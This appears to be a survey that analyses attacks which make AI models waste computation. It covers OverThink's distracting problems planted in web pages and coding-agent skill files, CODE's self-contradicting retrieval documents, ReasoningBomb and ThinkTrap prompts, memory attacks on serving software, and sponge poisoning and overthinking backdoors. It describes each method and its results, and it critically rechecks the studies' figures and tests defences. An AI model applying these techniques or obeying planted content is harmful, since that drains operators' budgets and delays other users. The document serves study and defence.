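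When several users or models share a computer, an attack on one can delay the others. Gu and colleagues describe an experiment in which altered images made devices send more of their work to a shared cloud model. Demand on the cloud slightly more than doubled, but because the service was already close to capacity, the 99th-percentile delay for other users' requests rose about tenfold in one simulated case. The same survey notes that safety filters can also be delayed when they share computing resources with other parts of a system.

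The remaining condition is how the system responds when an answer is late. In the SlowTrack simulations, late perception usually led to a crash. Gu and colleagues note that the safe-stop fallback described earlier would prevent the collision but not the loss of service. Designers would have to make sure that the software that detects the delay and applies the brakes does not depend on the slowed perception. Even then, a sudden stop on a fast road could endanger the people in the car and the drivers behind it.

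## OverThink: distracting problems hidden in what a reasoning model reads

The sign in Han and colleagues' experiment slowed the robot by giving its model more to reason about. A web page or file can do the same to a chatbot or coding assistant. In February 2025, researchers published an attack of this kind called OverThink, in which the attacker plants an unrelated problem in material that an application will read. The model works on the problem in its hidden reasoning, then correctly answers the user's question. The researchers have since revised the study to cover coding agents and models released as late as June 2026.

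In one example, the researchers asked what year a human first landed on Mars. Given an ordinary encyclopedia article, the model wrote 384 reasoning tokens and replied that nobody has landed there. After the researchers added a problem to the article, the model wrote 10,624 reasoning tokens and gave essentially the same reply. A user would have noticed little except a longer wait, but whoever paid for the application's tokens would have been charged for about 28 times as much reasoning.

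### Longer reasoning with the same answer

Let *q* be the user's question, *z* the page the application reads and *d* the text the attacker adds to it. The attacker wants to

maximise *R*(*q*, *z* + *d*) subject to *A*(*q*, *z* + *d*) = *A*(*q*, *z*)

where *R* is the number of reasoning tokens and *A* is the answer. In words, the attacker wants as much reasoning as possible without changing the answer. The two answers need not match word for word, since a model's wording varies from run to run anyway. The researchers checked whether the answer was still factually correct and whether it kept to the user's question. A language model did the scoring, and they corrected its mistakes by hand.

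The attacker has to choose *d* without knowing *q*, and can't change the user's question or the application's own instructions. The condition on the answer makes the attack harder still. Someone who types prompts that take a lot of compute directly into a service, as in ReasoningBomb, doesn't face this condition because they have no use for the answer. In a first test on five questions, a simple planted problem raised the reasoning of OpenAI's o1 model from 922 tokens to 6,110. But accuracy fell from 100% to 40%, and the solution to the planted problem often appeared in the reply, where a user would see it.

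The researchers therefore added text that gave the model a reason to keep the solution out of its answer. In another five-question test, o1 produced 9.7 times as much reasoning and answered every question correctly. They then had a second language model write variations of the text and kept those that produced the most reasoning, which raised the multiple to 18.1. Texts developed on one model also worked on others, where they multiplied reasoning by between 2.9 and 12, so an attacker may not need to know which model an application uses.

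### Why the model works on an irrelevant problem

Someone looking up Mars landings would skip a puzzle in the middle of the article. A language model receives the question and the article as one stretch of text, and it reasons for longer when that text seems to need more work. A planted puzzle can therefore lengthen the model's reasoning even when the user's question is trivial.

Two of the researchers' comparisons support this explanation. Making the material vaguer reduced o1's reasoning by about a fifth, although vagueness might be expected to increase it. Rewriting the material with an automatic tool, with the aim of lengthening the reasoning, shortened it by more than a third. Only adding a problem to solve greatly increased the reasoning. Similarly, unrelated text had barely slowed the models that Han and colleagues tested.

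Problems that take a model many tokens to solve can differ from those people find hard. Of the problems the researchers compared, sudoku puzzles and Markov decision processes were the most effective distractions. A Markov decision process describes a situation that changes step by step, partly by chance, with a reward at each step. A typical exercise is to calculate the expected total reward from a given starting point. Neither requires much insight, and a short program can solve small examples almost instantly. But both involve many small steps, and a model that works in text writes out each one and often checks it. The token count therefore probably depends more on the number of steps than on their difficulty.

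Models don't always complete the planted calculation. In one published reasoning record, the model judged the calculation too long and assumed that the results agreed. In another, it noted that someone might be trying to get it to do something unusual, ignored the calculation and answered from the relevant text.

### How much reasoning the attack added

The larger tests used nine models and three sets of questions. The 100 questions from FreshQA are about facts, some of which change over time, and the researchers supplied the relevant Wikipedia articles. The 100 from SQuAD are simple questions about short passages. The 150 from MuSR are about stories of several hundred words and require some deduction, such as working out who committed a murder. The researchers used one general text that could be added to any page. The table shows the average results for o1.

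| Questions | Normal reasoning tokens | Under attack | Increase | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA | 570 | 7,150 | 6,580 | 13× |
| SQuAD | 160 | 7,440 | 7,280 | 46× |
| MuSR, murder mysteries | 1,300 | 7,710 | 6,410 | 6× |
| MuSR, locating objects | 720 | 7,320 | 6,600 | 10× |
| MuSR, assigning people to tasks | 1,180 | 7,540 | 6,360 | 6× |

The factors vary from 6 to 46, but the increase is always between about 6,400 and 7,300 tokens. The planted problem takes roughly the same amount of work whatever the user asked. If a question normally needs *b* reasoning tokens and the planted problem adds *e*, the amplification factor is

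(*b* + *e*)/*b* = 1 + *e*/*b*

so it is highest for the easiest questions. The 46× on SQuAD, the largest factor in the study, mainly shows that o1 normally answers those questions with very little reasoning.

The study's abstract reports that reasoning increased by factors of up to 13 on FreshQA, 46 on SQuAD and 12 on MuSR, which matches the tables for this large test. The MuSR maximum came from OpenAI's o4-mini on the object questions. Across the nine models, the lowest factors were 3 on FreshQA and 13 on SQuAD. DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model, at most doubled its reasoning on MuSR, compared with a twentyfold increase on SQuAD.

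The study's conclusion gives a higher maximum for FreshQA, 27×. That figure comes from a separate test in which the researchers wrote the planted text for one page and refined it on GPT-5, whose reasoning rose to 15,500 tokens. The table gives the factor as 27.7, which corresponds to a baseline of about 560 tokens, but the same table lists a baseline of 640, which would make the factor 24.

Accuracy on FreshQA stayed within five percentage points of normal for all nine models. On the harder stories, it sometimes fell further. Claude 3.7's accuracy on the murder mysteries fell from 80% to 66%, and o3-mini's from 60% to 50%. These differences are uncertain because there were few questions, but an operator who tracked accuracy might have noticed them.

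### Images and coding agents

For images, the researchers added irrelevant material to pictures of everyday things such as apples and cats, then asked the models what one should know about the subject. The additions included unusual art styles, comparisons with other objects and labels in several languages. Reasoning rose by a factor of 1.5 for Claude Sonnet 5, 2.2 for GPT-5 and 2.7 for Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open model. The test had only 15 ordinary and 15 altered images. Not all of the extra reasoning was useless, because the altered pictures contained more to describe and the answers also became longer.

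The tests on coding agents are closer to ordinary use because the researchers ran three existing products with their standard settings. They asked the agents to write small Python programs, such as a blackjack game, and planted a problem in the project's introductory README file, its existing code, or a skill file, which contains reusable instructions for a type of task. Each case had 30 attacked runs. The table shows averages for normal runs and for attacks through skill files, which had the largest effect on reasoning.

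| Agent and model | Reasoning tokens | Factor | Other output tokens | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 186 → 795 | 4.3× | 2,657 → 9,929 | 3.7× |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 225 → 622 | 2.8× | 2,495 → 10,545 | 4.2× |
| OpenCode, Kimi K2.6 | 722 → 9,175 | 12.7× | 182 → 389 | 2.1× |

The abstract reports an increase of up to 17× for coding agents, but the largest increase in the table is 12.7×, the figure also given in the conclusion. All the finished programs passed their tests.

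The researchers describe Claude Code as the most robust of the three because its reasoning increased least, but its other output, which customers also pay for, more than quadrupled. The agents sometimes wrote extra files to solve the planted problem instead of reasoning through it. When the problem was in the existing code, Claude Code's reasoning rose by a factor of only 1.1, but its other output still roughly doubled. Counting only an agent's reasoning tokens can therefore miss most of the extra work.

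### Are newer models more vulnerable?

The researchers conclude that newer models are more vulnerable. On FreshQA, o3-mini, released in January 2025, wrote 2,180 reasoning tokens under attack, and GPT-5, released that August, wrote 3,610, about 1.7 times as many. The study's text gives this increase as 1.3×, which doesn't match its token counts. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, wrote 1,710 tokens, and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, wrote 3,900, or 2.3 times as many.

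The OpenAI results don't show a steady trend. On SQuAD, GPT-5 wrote 2,940 tokens under attack, well below o3-mini's 4,900. On FreshQA, o1, which is older than both, wrote 7,150, about twice as many as GPT-5. The Claude comparison uses total tokens under attack, so part of the increase may come from the newer model reasoning more about everything. The evidence shows that more capable models still spend tokens on planted problems, but it is too mixed to show that each generation is worse than the last.

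The researchers report that Fable 5 costs more than 16 times as much per token as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but they compare the older model's input price of $3 per million tokens with the newer one's output price of $50. The older model's output price was $15, so the real ratio is about 3.3. Because the newer model also used more tokens, the reasoning for one attacked question cost about 2.6 cents on the older model and 19.5 cents on the newer one. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for a later version, lists output at $40 per million tokens, so the same 3,900 tokens would cost 15.6 cents.

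### What the defences stopped and what they cost

The researchers first tried three commercial or open-source filters for harmful prompts (Llama Guard, Lakera and GA Guard), and none flagged the planted text. Such filters look for forbidden content or attempts to override a model's rules, and a mathematical exercise contains neither.

The OverThink paper then tested two ways of changing the material before the reasoning model sees it. In the first, GPT-4o removed everything that seemed irrelevant to the user's question. In the second, a model paraphrased the whole text, which can break up a planted problem while keeping the facts. The table gives the results on MuSR for a general planted text and for one written to fit the story.

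| Defence | Planted text | Reasoning tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 540 | 60% |
| None | general | 3,710 | 100% |
| Filtering | general | 3,030 | 0% |
| Filtering | fitted to the story | 450 | 30% |
| Paraphrasing | general | 250 | 50% |
| Paraphrasing | fitted to the story | 820 | 40% |

Against the general text, filtering left most of the extra reasoning in place, and the model no longer answered the user's question, which would have made the attack obvious. Against the fitted text, filtering removed the extra reasoning but cut accuracy to half its normal level, because the attacker had tied the planted problem to facts the model needed and the filter discarded both.

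In their summary, the researchers call the common defences largely ineffective, but paraphrasing reduced reasoning under the general attack to less than half its normal level, and under the fitted attack to about 1.5 times normal. With paraphrasing, accuracy was 10 to 20 points lower than without an attack. These accuracy figures are very rough. A planted problem appeared to raise accuracy from 60% to 100%, which makes little sense, so the test probably used only a handful of questions.

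Paraphrasing also requires the operator to generate extra tokens for every request, including the vast majority that contain no attack. The FreshQA articles averaged more than 7,000 tokens, so rewriting one in full would generate about as many tokens as the attack adds to o1's reasoning. A cheaper model could do the rewriting, but the user would still have to wait for it.

Lowering the model's effort setting helped only partly. At o1's highest setting, the attack raised reasoning from 810 to 10,180 tokens. At the lowest, it raised reasoning from 350 to 4,940 tokens, which is about half as many tokens under attack but a slightly larger proportional increase. The researchers suggest two defenses that they did not test. One is to choose the effort setting from the user's question alone, so that an attacker who controls only the page can't change it. The other is to monitor the reasoning for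 work on an unrelated problem.

### What one attacked question costs

The GPT-5 results on FreshQA are detailed enough to work out a full bill. An average question normally used about 7,500 input tokens, 560 reasoning tokens and 40 tokens of visible answer. The attack raised the input to 7,880 tokens and the reasoning to 3,610, and left the length of the answer unchanged. LLM Reference, a site that compares model prices, lists GPT-5 at $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens:

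- normal: 7,500 × $1.25/1,000,000 + 600 × $10/1,000,000 ≈ 1.5 cents
- under attack: 7,880 × $1.25/1,000,000 + 3,650 × $10/1,000,000 ≈ 4.6 cents

Reasoning tokens rose more than sixfold, but the cost only tripled, because most of the tokens in each request were input and the attack barely changed their number. The attack added 3.1 cents per question, or about $31,000 per million questions.

Nobody has measured how many tokens newer models use in this case. If they used the same number as GPT-5, the extra cost per question would be higher for some of them, at about 12.5 cents for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 15.6 cents for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6 Sol it would be almost the same as for GPT-5, because OpenAI charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens.

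Even at the highest of these prices, a planted page that an application read 1,000 times would add only about $156 to the bills. The attacker pays nothing per reading, so the attack can still be cheap relative to the damage, but serious losses would require a very popular page or many poisoned ones.

### CODE: documents that contradict themselves

A person can easily spot OverThink's general text, because a mathematical exercise is out of place in an article about Mars. *CODE* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) increased reasoning with documents that stay on the subject but contradict themselves. It targeted retrieval-augmented generation, in which an application searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the user's question and adds them to the prompt.

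Each planted document gives several figures for the quantity the user asks about, with a plausible reason for each. Real sources can disagree this way, for instance when one counts a country's islands at high tide and another at low tide. But the planted document's overall account of which claims are true contradicts its own evidence, so no reading makes everything consistent. The model compares the claims, tries to reconcile them, fails and checks again. Unlike a sudoku puzzle, which is finished once solved, the contradiction gives the model no clear point at which to stop.

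The researchers tested five commercial models on 200 questions from each of two datasets, HotpotQA and MuSiQue, choosing questions that required several facts and a numerical answer. They planted one document per question. The average amount of reasoning rose by factors of 5.32 to 24.72. The table shows the increases on HotpotQA without defences and with each of four defences.

| Model | Normal tokens | Under attack | Factor | Accuracy | Factor with defences |
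|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 383 | 7,996 | 21× | 50% → 75% | 5.3–14.6× |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1,549 | 10,721 | 6.9× | 57% → 72% | 4.0–5.6× |
| Qwen-Plus | 2,252 | 55,665 | 24.7× | 54% → 78% | 2.9–4.0× |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 941 | 9,795 | 10.4× | 50% → 62% | 5.4–8.4× |
| GPT-5.1 | 447 | 3,376 | 7.5× | 72% → 81% | 2.1–4.1× |

GPT-5.1's token total is close to GPT-5's under OverThink's general attack, although the two studies used different questions. Alibaba's Qwen-Plus generated more than 55,000 tokens per question, so the choice of model can affect the token count more than the choice of attack does.

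Zhang and colleagues also report larger factors, up to 43, when they calculate a factor for each question and average the results. Questions that normally need little reasoning produce very high factors and dominate that average. The factors in the table divide the average token count under attack by the normal average, so they are closer to the increase a customer would see on a bill.

Accuracy improved for every model, probably because one of the figures in each planted document was the correct answer. The attack is therefore hard to detect by monitoring accuracy, but the attacker must anticipate the question and know the answer, neither of which is necessary with OverThink's general text.

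Three of the defences instructed the model to be concise, to keep each reasoning step to a few words, or to stay within a stated number of reasoning tokens. The fourth scored the retrieved documents and removed those that seemed untrustworthy, but most of the planted ones got through. All four reduced the extra reasoning, but none eliminated it. The best defence differed from model to model, so an operator would have to test defences on the model in use. Filtering documents worked best for both DeepSeek models and worst for the other three, while the token budget was the most effective for GPT-5.1 and the least effective for DeepSeek-R1.

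### What the attacker must control

Both attacks need write access to something the application reads, such as a wiki page, a forum post, a shared document or a file in a public software project. The planted text must then reach the model, which the experiments largely assumed it would. OverThink put its text directly into the material given to the models. In the CODE tests, the search step found the planted document every time, but the researchers had written each document to match a particular question. On the open web, a planted page would have to compete with many others, editors might remove the text, and an application that passes on only short extracts might leave it out.

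The coding tests used real products, but the researchers supplied the poisoned files themselves, and it is unknown how often developers would load such a file from a stranger's project. The planted problem can also leave visible traces. In a demonstration with a chatbot and an uploaded document about Mars, the answer was correct but included a stray "true" from the planted problem, which an attentive user might have found odd.

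The researchers kept their experiments small, partly to avoid burdening the companies' services. They measured the extra tokens in individual requests but did not test whether planted pages could create enough extra work to slow the service for a provider's other customers.

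## ReasoningBomb and ThinkTrap: short prompts that tie up a shared service

In OverThink, the attacker plants text that somebody else's application will read. An attacker can also open an account with an AI service and send it prompts that take a long time to answer. The provider has to do the extra computation, and its other customers may wait longer because they share the same machines.

*ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, December 2025) and *ReasoningBomb* (Liu and colleagues, February 2026) both show that an attacker can use a short prompt to produce a very long reply. It is less clear whether such replies slow the service for other people, because that depends on how the provider's software divides its machines among customers.

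### How the searches work

Two attacks from 2025 had limitations that the newer ones needed to overcome. Engorgio used a model's internal parameters to find text that made the end-of-sequence token unlikely, which an attacker can't do when the provider keeps the parameters secret. AutoDoS needed only the model's replies, which it used to refine its prompts step by step. But in tests by Liu and colleagues, those prompts averaged more than 5,000 tokens, which made them costly to send and easy to spot.

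Another drawback of refining prompts by watching the replies is that each test takes longer as the prompts improve. When Liu and colleagues timed seven prompts on a server with eight data-centre GPUs, the weakest kept the model busy for 23 seconds and the strongest for 191. They therefore trained a small predictor to estimate how long a model would reason about a prompt, without generating the reasoning. They then trained a language model to write short puzzles that the predictor scored highly. The predictions were rough, correlating at about 0.56 with the true length for prompts outside its training data, but they were good enough to tell stronger prompts from weaker ones.

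ThinkTrap has no such predictor. Its search program sends a short prompt to the service, counts the tokens in the reply, and keeps adjusting the prompt to make the replies longer. The resulting prompts don't have to make sense to a person.

In *Inducing Overthink*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) altered mathematical word problems with the genetic search that Shumailov and colleagues had used for sponge examples. Their program recombines the facts and questions of different problems so that they no longer fit together, and keeps the versions that lead to long replies full of hesitation and self-correction. The largest increase they report is 26.1×, from DeepSeek-R1's longest reply to an original competition problem to its longest reply to an altered one. Average length on these problems rose by a factor of 24.8 for DeepSeek-R1, but by only 3.6 to 4.2 for the other three models (Qwen3-Thinking,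 OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash). Much of the effect required no search, since DeepSeek-R1's replies became about 12 times as long when people simply left a necessary fact out of the problems.

### How long the replies were

Liu and colleagues tested ten models, eight of them reasoning models. The table compares the most effective version of ReasoningBomb with other kinds of prompt.

| Prompts | Average tokens per reply |
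|---|---|
| Simple factual questions | 1,158 |
| Everyday reasoning questions | 4,267 |
| Problems from a 2024 mathematics competition | 11,926 |
| Puzzles written by the attack model before training | 12,201 |
| ReasoningBomb | 18,759 |

The eight reasoning models wrote an average of 19,263 reasoning tokens. This is higher than the total in the table because the table averages all ten models, and the other two wrote much shorter replies.

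Liu and colleagues report that their prompts caused 6 to 7 times as much output as benign queries, with the average of the first two rows as the baseline. The factor is about 16 compared with simple factual questions alone, and 4.4 compared with everyday reasoning questions. The study also gives an amplification ratio of 286.7×, but this is the length of the reply divided by the length of the prompt. A simple factual question scores 36× on the same measure, since a short question normally gets a longer answer.

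Training the small attack model made the replies about 54% longer, so its puzzles had already drawn replies nearly two-thirds as long before training. Competition problems written by people drew replies almost as long as the untrained model's puzzles did. A provider therefore can't assume that only specially made prompts cause long replies, and students and mathematicians send similar questions for good reasons.

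Results varied widely between models. MiniMax-M2 wrote an average of 30,924 tokens, while GPT-5 wrote 6,783 and Kimi K2, which doesn't produce separate reasoning, wrote 2,688. The figures for commercial models are less certain because Liu and colleagues used only 15 of their 150 prompts on each to avoid burdening the services. On GPT-5, OverThink's planted problems led to longer replies than ReasoningBomb, at 11,301 tokens per reply, but used much longer prompts.

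Engorgio's prompts produced replies averaging fewer than 750 tokens, shorter than the replies to ordinary factual questions. The test used models whose internals the attacker can't see, so it is little evidence of how well the prompts work on the open models Engorgio was designed for.

### What the filters missed

Liu and colleagues tested two filters that screen prompts before they reach a model. One measured how improbable the text was, which exposes gibberish. The other asked GPT-4o whether the prompt seemed designed to waste computation. Together the filters flagged every AutoDoS and Engorgio prompt but only 0.2% of ReasoningBomb prompts. Adding a check on the first 2,000 tokens of the reply raised the detection rate for ReasoningBomb to 1.6%.

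These rates partly reflect the researchers' instructions to GPT-4o, which classed legitimate puzzles and complex reasoning tasks as normal. ReasoningBomb prompts look like puzzles. A stricter filter might catch more of them, but it would also reject more legitimate questions. The check on replies already flagged 1.1% of replies to competition problems.

### A simulated server with one queue

To estimate the effect on other users, Liu and colleagues simulated a server that received both simple factual questions and ReasoningBomb prompts. When replies were limited to about 32,000 tokens, the malicious prompts took 64.3% of the computing time, though they made up 10% of requests.

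Those two numbers show how much more a malicious request cost than an ordinary one. If a share *p* of requests is malicious and each takes *x* times as long as an ordinary request, the malicious share of computing time is

*s* = *px*/(*px* + 1 − *p*)

Solving for *x* gives

*x* = *s*(1 − *p*)/(*p*(1 − *s*)) = (0.643 × 0.9)/(0.1 × 0.357) ≈ 16

This is also the ratio between the average reply lengths for ReasoningBomb and simple factual questions in the table above.

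The server completed half as many ordinary requests under attack, 4.28 per minute instead of 8.52. If each malicious request took 16 times as long, the rate should have fallen to about 3 per minute. The measured drop implies a factor of only about 9. Small samples probably explain some of the difference. The simulation used only ten malicious prompts, and even without an attack the server's speed varied from 7.89 to 9.65 requests per minute between settings that should hardly have affected short answers.

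The choice of ordinary traffic matters more, because simple factual questions need about the least computation of any requests a reasoning model receives. If the other users had sent everyday reasoning questions, which produced replies averaging 4,267 tokens, the same formula would give the attacker about a third of the computing time instead of two-thirds.

The simulated server also used all eight GPUs for one request at a time, in order of arrival, so anyone behind a ReasoningBomb prompt had to wait for the entire reply to finish. Commercial services rarely work this way, so the simulation is a better measure of how much computation an attacker can use up than of how long other customers would wait.

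### ThinkTrap's commercial tests and its own servers

Li and colleagues report that their attack can cut a service to 1% of its normal throughput, or make it fail completely, with no more than ten requests per minute. This collapse happened on their own machines. The attack also drew long replies from commercial services, but none of them collapsed. The abstract is easy to misread on this point because it gives the throughput result directly after saying that they tested commercial services.

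For the first part, Li and colleagues sent a limited number of queries to eight models in June and July 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and one of OpenAI's o4 models. They cut off every reply at 4,096 tokens, so the results show only that the models would write at least that much. The search for a successful prompt used about 10,000 tokens for four models and up to 100,000 for the others. They put the cost between about 2 cents for DeepSeek-R1 and 44 cents for the OpenAI model. They reported the attack to the providers in October 2025.

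The introduction places the collapse on a private server with 16 Huawei Ascend AI chips, where as few as five malicious prompts per minute increased response times by a factor of up to 100. The detailed results describe two smaller servers. One ran a language model with 8 billion parameters on four RTX 2080 Ti consumer graphics cards, and the other ran a model with 70 billion parameters on eight Ascend chips.

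On the smaller server, each prompt kept the model busy for about four minutes. With ten new prompts arriving every minute, about 40 were soon running at once. They slowed each other down, so still more accumulated. After 80 prompts, memory use on the busiest card had doubled to 8 gigabytes, and many requests began to fail.

Ordinary use might have overloaded this server too. Ten prompts a minute slowed it considerably even when Li and colleagues limited replies to 256 tokens, which is at most 2,560 tokens a minute, or about 43 per second. Ten people each asking for a couple of paragraphs every minute would probably have had much the same effect. The researchers also ran the model with Transformers, a library commonly used for experiments, instead of software designed to serve many users. The test shows how an attacker could disable a small self-hosted model, but it is weak evidence that the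 attack would work on a large provider.

A large provider's scale also protects it from a single account. Li and colleagues list weekly use of 63.2 billion tokens for DeepSeek-R1. An attacker who sent ten prompts a minute all week and received 4,096 tokens each time would generate about 0.41 billion tokens, less than 1% of that total. Replies of 32,000 tokens would raise the share to about 5%. Slowing the whole service would therefore take many accounts, although if a provider spreads its customers over separate groups of machines, a single account might still slow one group.

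### How a server handles many requests at once

To generate one token, a GPU has to read the model's parameters from memory, which often takes longer than the calculations. Serving software therefore groups requests into a batch and generates the next token for all of them in one pass. This barely slows any single request and lets the machine serve many more people.

Older software kept a batch together until every reply in it was complete. Suppose 16 requests share a batch, where 15 of them need 200 tokens each and an attacker's needs 20,000. The 15 short replies finish after 200 passes, but their places stay empty for the remaining 19,800 while other people wait for the next batch.

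Current serving software, such as the widely used open-source program vLLM, uses continuous batching. As soon as one reply finishes, a waiting request takes its place. In the same example, the attacker still occupies one place for 20,000 passes, but the other 15 places can handle 1,500 short requests in that time. Without the attacker, all 16 places would have handled 1,600, so the loss is about 6%.

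The software also stores data about the text of every running request, and this data grows with each new token. A request that has reached 20,000 tokens uses roughly 100 times as much memory as one that has reached 200. If the memory fills, the software must make new requests wait or interrupt a running one and restore its data later. A long reply can therefore delay other users' requests even though it occupies only one place in the batch.

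### Do long replies delay other people?

Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested this on vLLM in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, running an 8-billion-parameter model on one GPU. They made between half and three-quarters of the requests malicious, using LoopLLM, an attack that makes models repeat themselves at length. Other users waited only 3 to 5.7% longer for the first token of a reply. Each later token took about 5 milliseconds (roughly 7%) longer, because the GPU had more stored text to read at every step.

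Wang, Fan and colleagues conclude that attacks which only lengthen replies are largely ineffective against modern serving software. This contradicts the simplest version of the argument in ReasoningBomb and ThinkTrap, that a long reply delays everyone queued behind it. But their explanation assumes that the server has free memory and spare capacity, and continuous batching does not reduce the total amount of work.

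Whether an attack like ReasoningBomb overloads a server depends on how much spare capacity the server has. If 10 of every 100 requests take 16 times as long as the rest, as in the paper's simulation, the total work rises from 100 units to 90 + 160 = 250. A server that is normally 30% busy would be 75% busy, and its other users might notice little. One that is normally 60% busy would need 150% of its capacity, so requests would pile up for as long as the attack lasted. With these figures, the queue keeps growing only if the server normally uses more than 40% of its capacity.

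In a second experiment, Wang, Fan and colleagues tested what happens when memory runs short. The table gives the average time ordinary users waited for the first token under three earlier attacks that lengthen replies. ExtendAttack, which prolongs a model's reasoning, was the strongest on two of the three models.

| Model | No attack | Engorgio | LoopLLM | ExtendAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 0.15 s | 0.12 s | 1.80 s | 0.85 s |
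| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 0.13 s | 0.13 s | 3.46 s | 10.55 s |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled), 8 billion | 0.08 s | 0.10 s | 1.07 s | 13.29 s |

Engorgio had no noticeable effect, but the other two attacks caused delays that any user would notice. On Qwen3, the slowest 1% of requests under LoopLLM waited about a minute or longer. The software interrupted running requests hundreds or thousands of times in most tests of these two attacks, but never under Engorgio or without an attack. "Largely ineffective" is therefore too strong as a general conclusion. Long replies do little harm until the server runs out of room for them, but can then do a lot.

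Wang, Fan and colleagues also designed an attack on how the software manages its shared memory. It raised the average wait to between 5 and 105 seconds, depending on the model and the prompts. A provider can weaken the attack by limiting how much memory each customer's requests may hold, or by letting small requests go ahead of a large one that doesn't yet fit. The researchers also neutralised it by spreading a model over eight GPUs, which provided enough memory.

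Fair scheduling also protected Li and colleagues' server with eight Ascend chips from ThinkTrap. The software gave each request a fixed number of tokens and then sent it to the back of the queue, so no single reply could occupy the machine for long. However, people who wanted long answers had to wait through repeated interruptions. Li and colleagues warn that several attackers acting together could still fill the queue.

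Other ways of speeding up a server can also let one customer's requests affect another's. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together, which saves time when the drafts are good. *Adversarial Prompts for Acceptance Collapse in Speculative Decoding* (2026) argues that a prompt can make the large model keep rejecting the drafts, and that the wasted work may also delay other requests on the same GPU.

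None of these studies measured delays to other customers of a commercial service. Measuring them properly would mean slowing the service for people who had not agreed to take part.

### What the attacker pays

An attacker who pays per token also pays for the long replies. At GPT-5's price of $10 per million output tokens, the average ReasoningBomb reply from that model costs the attacker 6.8 cents, so a thousand would cost $68, all paid to the provider. The attack would be expensive, but it could still slow other customers if the machines were nearly full.

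For this reason, Liu and colleagues assume that the attacker uses free trials or flat-rate subscriptions, possibly through many accounts. Li and colleagues also point to subscriptions in their conference slides, and their paper mentions third-party services that offer open models for free. In these cases the provider would lose less than the list price, since that price normally covers more than electricity and hardware.

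### Repeating the attacks on newer models

All three commercial models in the ReasoningBomb study now have successors. *SMTrap* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) retests the attack on seven newer models. The table compares models from the six companies that appear in both studies.

| Company | Original test | Tokens per reply | Later test | Tokens per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 24,701 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 5,739 |
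| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 6,783 | GPT-5.5 | 2,491 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 21,646 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14,388 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | 21,538 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 69,644 |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-M2 | 30,924 | MiniMax M2.7 | 34,944 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2 | 2,688 | Kimi K2.6 | 26,315 |

The newer models from the three American companies wrote less than the earlier ones, and those from the three Chinese companies wrote more. The comparison is imperfect because Sonnet and Opus are different lines of Claude models, and Kimi K2.6 is a reasoning model while Kimi K2 was not. The original test also stopped DeepSeek-R1 at 32,768 tokens, so no prompt could have made it match the later result.

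The repeat study gave weaker support for two of the original findings. ReasoningBomb had clearly outperformed AutoDoS in the first study, but in the repeat AutoDoS produced slightly longer replies, averaging 27,860 tokens compared with 26,411 for ReasoningBomb. A GPT-4o filter flagged 6 of 30 ReasoningBomb prompts (20%), while the combined input filters in the original study had caught 0.2%. The new rate is imprecise because it is based on only 30 prompts, but it is hard to reconcile with the old one.

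Yang and colleagues also entered the prompts into OpenAI's ordinary web interface. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.5 reasoned for an average of 36 seconds and GPT-5.4 for 70 seconds, which is a modest burden for a single request.

ThinkTrap was not among the attacks they repeated, and its prompts would probably not have worked. When Li and colleagues sent prompts made for one small model to unrelated newer models, most replies were shorter than 800 tokens. The prompts worked better on models trained on the same DeepSeek data. An attacker would therefore have to search for new prompts for most new models. The altered word problems of Wang, Cao and colleagues transferred better. On a set of simple arithmetic problems, those made with a small open model made the average replies of four larger models 2.3 to 8.1 times as long. This may be because they depend on a difficulty that many models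 share instead of one model's response to an odd string of text.

Despite their low counts, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 can still be made to reason at length. Yang and colleagues wrote their own prompts, using logic puzzles that are laborious to solve by trial and error. On one type of puzzle, GPT-5.5 wrote an average of 31,029 tokens and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote 124,522. GPT-5.4 spent an average of almost 22 minutes on each puzzle of this type in the web interface. The test did not include models that OpenAI and Anthropic have released since, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

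When Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 pass such puzzles to a conventional solver program and returned the solver's answer directly to the user, token use fell by about 90%. This works only for problems that the service can recognise and a solver can handle, which excludes most questions that make a model reason for a long time.

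## Models trained to be slow: sponge poisoning and overthinking backdoors

Sponge examples, planted problems and laborious puzzles exploit normally trained models. An attacker can also build the weakness into a model by training it for a customer, tampering with its training data or publishing it on a site where developers download models. Whoever runs the model then pays for the extra computation.

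Sponge poisoning makes a network use more energy on every input. An overthinking backdoor makes a reasoning model write far more than usual, but only when the input contains a trigger, a pattern the attacker chose.

### How sponge poisoning cancels a chip's savings

A sponge image slightly reduces the efficiency of a chip that skips zeros, but only while the chip is processing that image. Cinà and colleagues instead changed the network so that ordinary images produce few zeros for the chip to skip.

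Normal training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its errors. For a share of the training updates, sponge poisoning instead minimises

prediction error − λ × number of active neurons

where a neuron is active if its output isn't zero, and λ sets how much activity counts relative to accuracy. Because the formula subtracts the activity, the network improves its score by activating more neurons, provided that its errors don't rise too much.

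The two aims need not conflict much, because a neuron that outputs a tiny number instead of zero may barely affect the answer, but the chip can no longer skip the multiplication.

Cinà and colleagues tested two image classifiers on three datasets and estimated energy use with the simulated chip from the original sponge-example study. The table shows results for their stronger attack, in which the attacker controlled 15% of training updates. The energy factor compares each poisoned network with a normally trained one.

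| Pictures | Network | Energy saved by skipping zeros | Energy factor | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | ResNet-18 | 25% → 8% | 1.23× | 92.3% → 90.9% |
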